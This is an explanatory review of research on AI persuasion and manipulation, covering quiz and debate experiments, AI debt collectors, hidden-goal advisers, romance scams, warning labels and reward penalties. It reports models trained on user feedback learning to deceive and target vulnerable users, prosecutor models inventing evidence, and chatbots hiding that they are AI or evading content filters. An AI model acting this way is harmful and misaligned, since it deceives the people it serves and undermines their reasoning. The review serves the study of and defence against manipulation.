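Quiz questions have right answers, so researchers can tell for certain which choice was best, which they can't do with books. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Both kinds of persuader tried to steer quiz takers towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

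| | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when steered towards the right answer | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct when steered towards the wrong answer | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 per cent of answers right and about 30 per cent wrong. When Claude was misleading people, the share of wrong answers rose to 45 per cent, about twice the increase that human persuaders achieved. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", so they had some reason to be careful.

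At the start of the quiz, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about 1 point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer despite its arguments, they followed it 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. When people resisted a human persuader in the same way, it made no significant difference to how often they followed that persuader afterwards.

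A second experiment compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the first. The model was better than the humans at misleading people but not significantly better at helping them. This comparison is weaker because the data on the model and the humans came from separate experiments.

The quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' study had no strong attachment to their answers, and most could lose only part of a bonus. They also had ten chances to find out that their partner was unreliable, unlike a person who talks to a sales agent once and learns months later that its advice was bad.

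Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, described a different kind of game in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025). Some 16,000 people had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI, but AI systems were still better than humans at getting secrets out of them. In a negotiation, a secret such as a reservation price is worth money.

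### Debaters and professional fundraisers

Paid volunteers are a weak benchmark for human persuasion, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current models with people of proven skill in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study by the AI Security Institute and several universities. In the first three experiments, participants discussed British policy questions by text and rated their agreement before and after. The table gives the average shift on a 100-point scale, relative to a non-political chat.

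| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

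Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Liu and colleagues had suggested that confident words such as "definitely" were one reason for Claude's success in the quiz. But in the newer study, the AI won despite using fewer such words than the human persuaders.

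Nobody in those three experiments lost anything by changing their mind. In the fourth, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Claude's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

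Among 2,888 participants, Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation on another subject, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The 95 per cent interval for the canvassers runs from about 1.5 to 12 pence, so "three times as effective" is only a rough description. Most of Claude's advantage came from larger gifts, but it also increased the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

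The donation experiment is a much better test than the predicted donations of simulated people, but it favoured the machine in some ways. Canvassers normally talk to people, but here they had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start writing until the other person had replied. The experiment also didn't include an AI limited to human speed, so it can't show whether volume explains the result for money as it seems to for opinions. And a £1 bonus that people have just received is easier to give away than a monthly payment from their own account.

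The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1, and neither the earlier conversations with Claude nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters little to a charity that wants one donation or a shop that wants one sale, because it already has the money.

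### When people don't argue back

Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, studied the effect that believing one or the other has by itself. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), he describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view.

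People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had either no real opinions or fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing with an AI and so spent less effort defending their own position.

This seems to contradict the debt study, in which borrowers gave in less to an obvious machine. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as skilled salespeople did, but announcing at the start that they were AI cut their success rate by 80 per cent.

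One way to reconcile these findings is to separate belief from action. If someone stops defending a view about morning exercise, little else keeps them from changing it, but a borrower who doesn't argue with a machine can still keep the money. Arguing back may even be a sign of engagement, since a borrower who explains why they can't pay gives the caller an objection to address. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly, and the older callers differed from current models in many other ways. It does suggest that Tomaino's result should not be applied to payments without a test in which people have to pay.

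### Attention outside the laboratory

Several writers doubt that results like these will carry over to ordinary life. Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them once they are listening, and the experiments get that attention by paying people to talk to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, since their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and few people would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. Simon also cites an estimate that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included.

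Linch (2026) concludes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI's advantage over professionals "probably" does not extend outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finding no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology.

The objection is convincing for political messages that nobody asked for. It applies less well to a shopping assistant, which doesn't have to win the customer's attention because the customer starts the conversation and wants a recommendation. The book experiment took a median of about 11 minutes, including its questionnaires. Salvi and colleagues cite a figure that roughly 23 per cent of American consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. But shoppers can also compare prices elsewhere or leave,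 which the experiment made difficult or pointless.

Debt collectors can get around the problem in a different way, by calling repeatedly. In the Chinese study, AI callers phoned each borrower nearly five times on the second day, and borrowers answered about 14 per cent of the calls. First answered calls lasted 28 seconds on average, yet the program recorded a promise to pay in 44 per cent of them. A short call can be enough because late borrowers already know what it is about and what will happen if they ignore it.

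But attention isn't the only obstacle with those borrowers, since human callers reached the same kind of people by the same means and recovered more. In Baidu's live insurance sales, even the improved agent converted only 2.24 per cent of customers, compared with the 61 per cent of readers who chose a sponsored book. The readers had to choose something and paid nothing for it, which is a good reason not to read the laboratory percentages as sales forecasts.

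### Debt collectors already at work

Lenders have adopted these systems without waiting for better evidence. *AI Is Taking Over the Most Cursed Job in the World* (Knibbs, 2026), a WIRED article, describes a "mad dash" to automate collection calls. According to Futurism's account of the article, Altur, which runs AI call centres, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month. If people answered as rarely as they did in China, Altur would have about 340,000 conversations a month. Its co-founder calls debt collectors some of the industry's "best early adopters".

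The low cost of a call helps explain the rush to use AI callers. When Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay from the money recovered, the gap between human and AI callers on debts near 300 yuan was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, human callers remained slightly more profitable when the researchers weighted the results by the amount owed. These figures leave out the costs of recruiting and managing staff and of developing the software. So a lender can have a good reason to use an AI caller even if it persuades fewer people.

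An AI debt collector's mistakes harm the person it calls rather than the lender. Futurism reports that a man named Ben spent several minutes with an AI collector before it transferred him to a human, who confirmed that the debt had already been settled. Debts are often resold with poor records, so a collector has to recognise that someone who refuses to pay may be right. A program that treats every refusal as resistance to overcome would get more people to pay debts they don't owe as it became more persuasive.

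The systems also gather a lot of sensitive information. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (David, 2026) reports that security holes at Credit Nirvana, an Indian company, exposed 315,000 call recordings and 6.6 million accounts, some with identity cards and full credit reports. The company fixed the holes in June 2026, on the day it learned of them, and there were no reports that anyone had used them besides the researcher who found them.

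PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI 'Still Too Much'?* (2026) describes AI systems that some lenders now use to let borrowers ask for more time or smaller payments. Staff review cases in which the borrower still can't afford the terms. The Chinese program could only extend the deadline to the end of the day, so its results are weak evidence of how borrowers respond to a system that can change what they owe each month.

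## From persuasion to manipulation: experiments and misuse

A shop, a charity or a lender can usually say openly what its persuasive system is for. The same methods also work for aims that the other person would reject if they knew them. Four features of these systems could do harm: a reward based only on agreement, knowledge of a person's weak points, a goal that the person can't see, and the ease of trying again with someone else. Experiments with people have tested hidden goals, but the evidence on the other three features comes mainly from simulations, interviews and crime reports.

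### Rewarding agreement, however it comes about

Most of the training methods described earlier reward the persuader when the counterpart agrees, buys or pays, even if the counterpart does so because of a false claim.

General-purpose language models could learn to manipulate in a similar way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that they first learn from text, such as novels, that contains examples of manipulation. Developers then often train them to give answers people approve of. If an authoritative tone leads people to approve wrong answers, this training reinforces the tone.

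Williams and Carroll (2024) tested the effect of such a reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up real users can give a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the behaviour hard to find, since someone who checked 50 conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

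This experiment is the clearest evidence on both the reward and the use of weak points, but its users were programs that the researchers had made vulnerable. It shows what a model can learn in training if such users exist, but not how many real people are like them. The closest evidence from people is the British study of political persuasion, in which the most persuasive prompt also made GPT-4o less accurate, though that effect came from instructions rather than training.

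Gausen has a related worry about training that optimises for people's short-term preferences. In long-running studies, people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A system rewarded for return visits would score well despite this drop in enjoyment.

A model may also try to manipulate people to achieve another goal. In a cybersecurity test described in the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve its code, but failed.

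### Advisers with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI adviser that might be working against them. Of these, 116 considered three shopping decisions: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and which online clothes shop to use. The other 117 considered three emotional problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

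In each situation, the researchers described what a fictional user needed and offered four options, one of which was clearly the most suitable. For purchases, the harmful options were:

- a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist
- a product with unnecessary features that cost more than the user's budget
- a product with a low initial price and a subscription that would exceed the budget over time

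For emotional problems, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

Participants rated every option out of ten, talked to one of three GPT-4o advisers for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user's interests. The manipulative adviser had hidden instructions to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third adviser had the same hidden goal plus a list of established psychological tactics, such as creating urgency or guilt.

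The table shows what happened to people's highest-rated option, as a share of all choices.

| Change after the conversation | Purchases: neutral | Purchases: hidden goal | Purchases: hidden goal and tactics | Emotional: neutral | Emotional: hidden goal | Emotional: hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
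| Stayed with a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 21.4% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Stayed with the best option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 26.8% |
| Moved towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The first row includes people who switched from one harmful option to another. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (62.3 per cent with the hidden goal and 35.8 per cent with the neutral agent), but the figures above match its results section and detailed tables.

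Participants ended up choosing a harmful option in about half of purchase decisions with the neutral adviser, and in about 85 per cent with either manipulative adviser. No group considered the options without an adviser, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to manipulate over purchases than over emotional problems, perhaps because they trust an AI to be objective about products. The table supports this only weakly. Harmful moves were more common for purchases even with the neutral agent, and the hidden goal raised their frequency only slightly more for purchases (33 percentage points) than for emotional problems (30).

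#### Did the psychological tactics help?

Adding the list of tactics to the hidden goal had no detectable effect. Harmful moves were about 1 to 2 points less common with the list than without it. In the ratings for purchases, the agent with tactics seemed to push people further from the best option, but the difference between the two manipulative agents was not significant. For emotional problems, the difference was in the opposite direction. With about 115 choices per group, a true difference of 10 points in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

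Besides its hidden goal, the agent without the list had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, and a promise of 100 points for the target option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best. GPT-4o had presumably also seen most of the tactics in its training data. The result therefore shows that misusing a model of this kind requires no expertise in psychology, which is more worrying than if the list had been essential.

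Most people didn't notice the manipulation. For purchases, 87 per cent of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden goal called it helpful, compared with 79 per cent for the agent with tactics and 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. Without being asked, 13 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the agent with only a hidden goal, and 29 per cent did so for the one with tactics. The tactics may have made the ulterior motive easier to notice, although this difference was not significant either. For emotional problems, fewer than 10 per cent noticed anything with either of these agents.

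#### What the experiment leaves open

All three agents, including the neutral one, received the participant's scores on a short personality test, so the experiment can't show whether knowing someone's weak points makes manipulation more effective. It also doesn't identify who is most at risk. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to shift toward harmful choices about purchases. But they tested 27 personal and situational factors for each kind of decision, and only two of the 54 results were significant, about as many as expected by chance.

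The experiment also had no agent that pursued the same harmful goal openly, so it can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of hiding it. The book experiment did compare open and hidden goals, but its estimate of the effect of disclosure was inconclusive. Sabour and colleagues' participants played a fictional user and lost nothing by choosing badly. For ethical reasons, the researchers also excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness, which left out some of the people manipulation might harm most.

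### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

In a much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) from whether people change as a result (efficacy). They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three subjects (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 people in total. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

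They measured propensity as the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers used another language model for the counting, after comparing its judgements with people's. They trusted it only for public policy, so there are no propensity figures for finance or health.

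The experiments measured efficacy by asking participants to rate their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A move from 60 to 90 after the model argued in that direction counted as a strengthened belief, and a move from 40 to above 50 as a reversed position. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They were asked to donate to a campaign group in the policy task, invest in a mix of two funds in the finance task, and try a food supplement in the health task. The groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants learned this only afterwards.

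Each person was in one of three conditions. In the first, the model had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues. In the second, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or make up information. In the third, people read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to an AI.

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it had the explicit instructions, compared with 8.8 per cent when it did not. Even at the lower rate, 37 per cent of conversations with five replies would contain at least one cue, if each reply carried the same independent risk. An operator who gives a model a goal and forbids deception can therefore still get some manipulative replies.

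The table summarises the significant differences in efficacy. The "instructed" model was given explicit instructions to manipulate, and the "goal only" model was not.

| Subject | Strengthened belief | Reversed belief | Signed a petition or asked for advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | No difference |
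| Finance | Instructed beat goal only, and both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | No difference | Both beat the cards |
| Health | Goal only did worse than the cards | Instructed beat goal only and the cards | No difference | No difference |

Higher propensity did not reliably mean higher efficacy. On public policy, the only subject with figures for both, the instructed model used manipulative cues more than three times as often but changed no more minds. It did better on one measure in finance and one in health. These results come from a far larger sample than those of Sabour and colleagues but broadly agree with them. In that earlier work, adding a list of tactics to the hidden goal had no further effect.

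The results for individual cues were also mixed. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. No cue was associated with what people did afterwards. These are only correlations. For instance, a model might appeal to fear or guilt mainly when someone is already resisting.

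The term "efficacy" can also mislead in a study of manipulation, because the measure counts every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments. A person who moves money to the safer fund after a sound explanation of risk counts the same as one who moves it because the model frightened them. The study therefore measures attempts at manipulation and success at persuasion, but not successful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy".

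The weak results in health have several possible explanations. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health topics, perhaps because safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. The cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they presented information as reviews from a focus group.

Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health tasks, even though their beliefs strengthened less. A safety test that covers only British or American users, or records only opinions, could miss such effects.

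### Scams that begin as friendships

Criminals have already used language models in romance-baiting scams. In these scams, a stranger befriends or romances the victim by text message over weeks or months, then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in South-East Asia. Most were human trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to do the work.

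In one scam operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on finding victims and gaining their trust, almost entirely in writing. They kept pursuing people who had money and seemed lonely or trusting, and dropped those who were poor or sceptical. This is clear evidence that scammers select victims by their personal weaknesses, though human workers did the selecting.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they then interviewed said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve the style of messages and draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people. The main obstacle to full automation was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than access to the models. Senior staff also kept the final stage, in which the victim hands over money, for themselves.

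#### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a program could build trust on its own by asking volunteers to chat with two strangers on WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was a language-model agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training. All the conversations were platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

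Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent installed the app at the program's request and 18 per cent at the human's. They also rated the program as more trustworthy and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all of them dropped the idea. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a program, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight.

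The difference in installations is about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, a puzzle game for the human and a productivity tool for the program, so some of the gap may be due to the app. The human partners were not experienced scammers, and they had less reason to try hard than someone who faces violence for missing a quota. Installing a free app is also far easier than sending a stranger one's savings. The experiment shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false identity through a week of regular conversation with people, but it did not measure how much money such a program could steal.

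The researchers also checked whether existing safeguards would catch these conversations. They instructed three commercial models to pose as human, then asked each in several ways whether it was an AI. None disclosed that it was in any of the 300 attempts. They then ran three content filters on 250 artificial conversations from the friendly stages of a romance scam. The filters flagged only a few, always because of a harmless message. A filter that checks one message at a time has little to detect in these conversations, since a scammer's kind question about someone's day looks the same as a friend's. By contrast, Meta's Llama Guard 3 had caught 98 per cent of artificial tax scams, which contain threats and demands.

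### What fraud reports count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, about 2 per cent of all complaints. It is the first edition in the report's 25-year history to list them separately, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* (2026).

| Type of complaint | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share | Average loss, all | Average loss, AI-related |
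|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |

AI-related complaints involve nearly twice the average loss, largely because so many of them are about investment scams, which cost victims more in any case. Within investment scams, the average loss was 22 per cent higher when the complaint mentioned AI, while in romance scams it was 24 per cent lower. The figures therefore don't show that AI makes scams more costly.

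Complaint figures probably understate how common AI is in scams, because they count only complaints that mention AI and, as the FBI points out, many victims don't realise AI was involved. Only 6 per cent of complaints about investment scams mentioned AI, whereas every insider Gressel and colleagues asked said workers used it daily. The two groups are not directly comparable, since the interviews covered one region and one kind of scam, but the contrast suggests a large undercount.

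However, the category is much wider than persuasive conversation and includes cloned voices that imitate a relative in trouble and fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment. These totals don't show how much money a chatbot's arguments brought in, or how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI.

The FBI also says that investment scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its target, but it gives no count. The experiments described here did not measure the effect of such repetition, because each participant dealt with one program for a limited time. A program that deceived one person in a thousand would look like a failure in a laboratory, but it would deceive 1,000 people in a million conversations. The insiders' comments on cost suggest that AI was not yet the cheapest way to run the long conversations of a romance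 scam, though falling AI prices could change that.

### What separates a sales pitch from a scam

The same methods have good uses. Sabour and colleagues cite research on programs that encourage donations, exercise and vaccination. Hate-speech researchers use similar planners to argue with people who attack minorities. Claude's successful appeals for Save the Children are another example. An open sales pitch is not manipulation, even if it works and the seller profits, because the buyer knows what the seller wants and can allow for it.

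Openness about the goal is therefore one feature that separates the cases. Sabour and colleagues note that people expect advertisers to be selling something but tend to see an AI assistant as neutral. Their manipulative agents relied on this by posing as advisers, just as the scammers pose as friends. But openness isn't enough, because a seller whose motives are obvious can still lie about a bicycle's brakes.

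A good cause doesn't excuse manipulative means. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone undermines a person's ability to reason, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person ends up worse off. A program that invents a crime statistic to calm someone's hatred of migrants causes process harm even if everyone is better off afterwards. Even if reducing hatred seems worth a lie, the person may discover the lie and trust the next correction less.

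Knowing a person's weak point can help a program support them or exploit them. A health program that knows someone is lonely might suggest that they call a friend, while a scammer uses the same fact to decide whom to pursue. The important difference is whether the person shares the purpose for which the information is used. This is hardest to judge in debt collection, since borrowers may well want to clear their debts, but not on terms they can't afford.

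One practical test is to tell people afterwards what the persuader was trying to do and let them choose again. When the book experiment did this, the share of people who kept their book fell only slightly. Sabour and colleagues also told participants the truth at the end but did not report a second set of ratings, which would have shown how many harmful choices persisted after participants learned the truth. Victims of investment scams often learn the truth only when they try to withdraw their money.

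## Protecting the person on the other side

Telling people the truth afterwards does little to help those who have already paid. Other protections work earlier, by warning people during the conversation, giving them an assistant, or limiting what the persuader may do. The law and developers' own rules also set some limits.

### Labels that reveal a machine

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested a simple warning on 790 online workers. A chatbot asked each worker to give part of their $2 pay to Save the Children. Some workers saw the warning label "Jessie (bot)" beside every message, and the others saw only the name "Jessie".

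Labelling the chatbot as a bot hardly affected whether people thought it was human. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36 per cent thought they were talking to a person, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw only "Jessie". But the odds of giving were about 55 per cent higher among people who took the chatbot for a human, and personal questions, such as whether they had children, worked better on them. People who saw the plain name but suspected a bot were the least likely to give.

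People who found the chatbot competent and natural were more likely to think it was human, and a good conversation might lead to a donation either way. The link between thinking the chatbot was human and donating therefore doesn't prove that the mistake made people generous. Among people who believed the label they saw, those shown "(bot)" made fewer donations, but this comparison leaves out everyone who doubted the label, so the two groups are no longer random.

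By 2026, most people in a text chat could tell without a label that they were talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. At least 98 per cent knew it was an AI, even among those who saw no label. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no meaningful difference to persuasion. Opinions shifted by 13.1 points out of 100 with the label and 12.6 without it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) had found the same for written messages.

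A label may matter more when people can't easily tell that they're talking to a program, as in the week-long WhatsApp experiment, where nearly all the volunteers took the program for a person. A label also doesn't change the content of the conversation. The 2020 chatbot could tell people that it would donate too, and in one dialogue it posed the question of what it would do if it were raising its children in Syria.

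### Labels that reveal a purpose

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its goal. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

The experiment can't show which part of the notice worked. Learning that a chatbot has been instructed to hide its goal may be more off-putting than learning only that it has one. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas outside the experiment some people would read the notice and leave.

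Another weakness of the notice is that the persuader's operator has to provide it. People who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties, so an honest operator faces a backlash that a dishonest one can avoid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

Informative warnings don't always work. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues could not establish that a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced sponsored choices. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a test with 2,610 people and a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. People thought differently of the chatbot, but it influenced them just as much. One possible reason is that this banner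 described a general tendency, while the British notice specified the conclusion the chatbot would push.

### Warnings during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that identifies manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies, which a notice at the start of a conversation can't do. After the third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under a reply shows whether it applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlights the phrase, names the tactic and explains what hidden aim it may serve.

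The researchers had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice, for example about managing money, while it secretly steered them towards a harmful belief. On a 100-point scale, people moved 15.3 points towards that belief without the interface and 3.3 points with it. The interface also made them trust the chatbot's intentions much less, but it had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow its advice.

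The chatbot chose its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface read that choice, which no consumer product would be able to do. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. The 78 per cent therefore shows what accurate warnings could achieve if someone could produce them.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor that reads only the conversation. It runs separately from the chatbot and looks for five broad patterns, such as flattery and favouring a brand. In the study, 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use such patterns.

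| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning when a pattern appeared | 53.7% |
| The same warning, plus a question to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the plain warning made a significant difference compared with no protection. Briefing people about the patterns beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the steering. But with only about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the other versions.

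Participants could also flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. The plain warning reduced compliance but did not make people better at flagging manipulation. In the other study, only 5 per cent of messages from people using the interface challenged the chatbot's motives, while 28 per cent disputed its arguments. Protections that rely on people to recognise and report manipulation will probably miss most of it.

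### Counting the other side's interest

Warnings do not change the persuader itself. A developer could instead change its reward, for example to the *X* + *λY* used in the earlier self-play experiment, where *X* is the persuader's gain and *Y* is the counterpart's.

The bicycle example shows a limit of this approach. An honest sale at 150 gives the seller 30 and the buyer 10, while the lie about the brakes gives the seller 50 and the buyer −10. If *λ* is 0.5, the honest sale scores 30 + 5 = 35 and the lie scores 50 − 5 = 45. The lie scores higher for every value of *λ* below 1, because it moves 20 from the buyer to the seller without changing the total. Removing this advantage would require a seller that cares about the buyer's money at least as much as its own, and few businesses would deploy one.

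A fixed rule can be stricter. A ban on deals that leave the buyer worse off would block the sale at 170, but the seller could still lie and charge 159. A ban on false statements would block both sales and cost the seller 20 compared with the sale at 170. It would also be easier to enforce, because checking a statement about the brakes doesn't require knowing what the bicycle is worth to this buyer.

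Wei, Desai and colleagues measured the drawbacks of a similar rule in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026). They trained two small models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court, with a larger model as the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when a prosecutor invented evidence. Rewarded only for making the juror more confident of guilt, the models went from about one invented claim per case to more than six when the juror was hard to persuade.

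The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic a model used, such as false information or threats. If the juror starts at a 10 per cent probability of guilt, an honest case that raises this to 60 per cent earns 0.50. A case that raises it to 95 per cent with an invented witness and a threat would have earned 0.85, but the two penalties reduce that to 0.25.

| Training | Persuasive effect: 4B model | Forbidden tactics: 4B model | Persuasive effect: 8B model | Forbidden tactics: 8B model |
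|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for persuasion only | +76% | up more than 25% | +132% | up more than 25% |
| With penalty | +27% | −57% | +26% | −55% |
| With penalty, after copying clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | +31% | −72% | +49% | −61% |

The penalised models still became more persuasive, but they improved less than half as much as models trained without the penalty. The penalty reduced coercion more than falsehood, perhaps partly because it counts types of tactic, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness can invent more without increasing its penalty. The same model played the juror and judged which tactics the prosecutor had used, so the results depend heavily on its judgement.

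Two gentler remedies had little lasting effect. Models that received a list of forbidden tactics went back to using them as training continued, even when their written reasoning referred to the rules. Training models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it but hardly changed how often they used forbidden tactics.

Honesty might be less of a disadvantage for models that have not been trained to bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five general-purpose models haggled over cheap goods, with only one side knowing the other's reservation price. The informed side was typically misleading but still got the smaller share of the gain. The uninformed side opened with bolder offers and conceded less. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for profit made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. The researchers did not test an honesty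 rule, but *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that adjusting a sales agent's internal activity towards honesty lowered its sales score. Using a prompt alone to make the agent equally honest lowered the score more.

### A confidant for both sides

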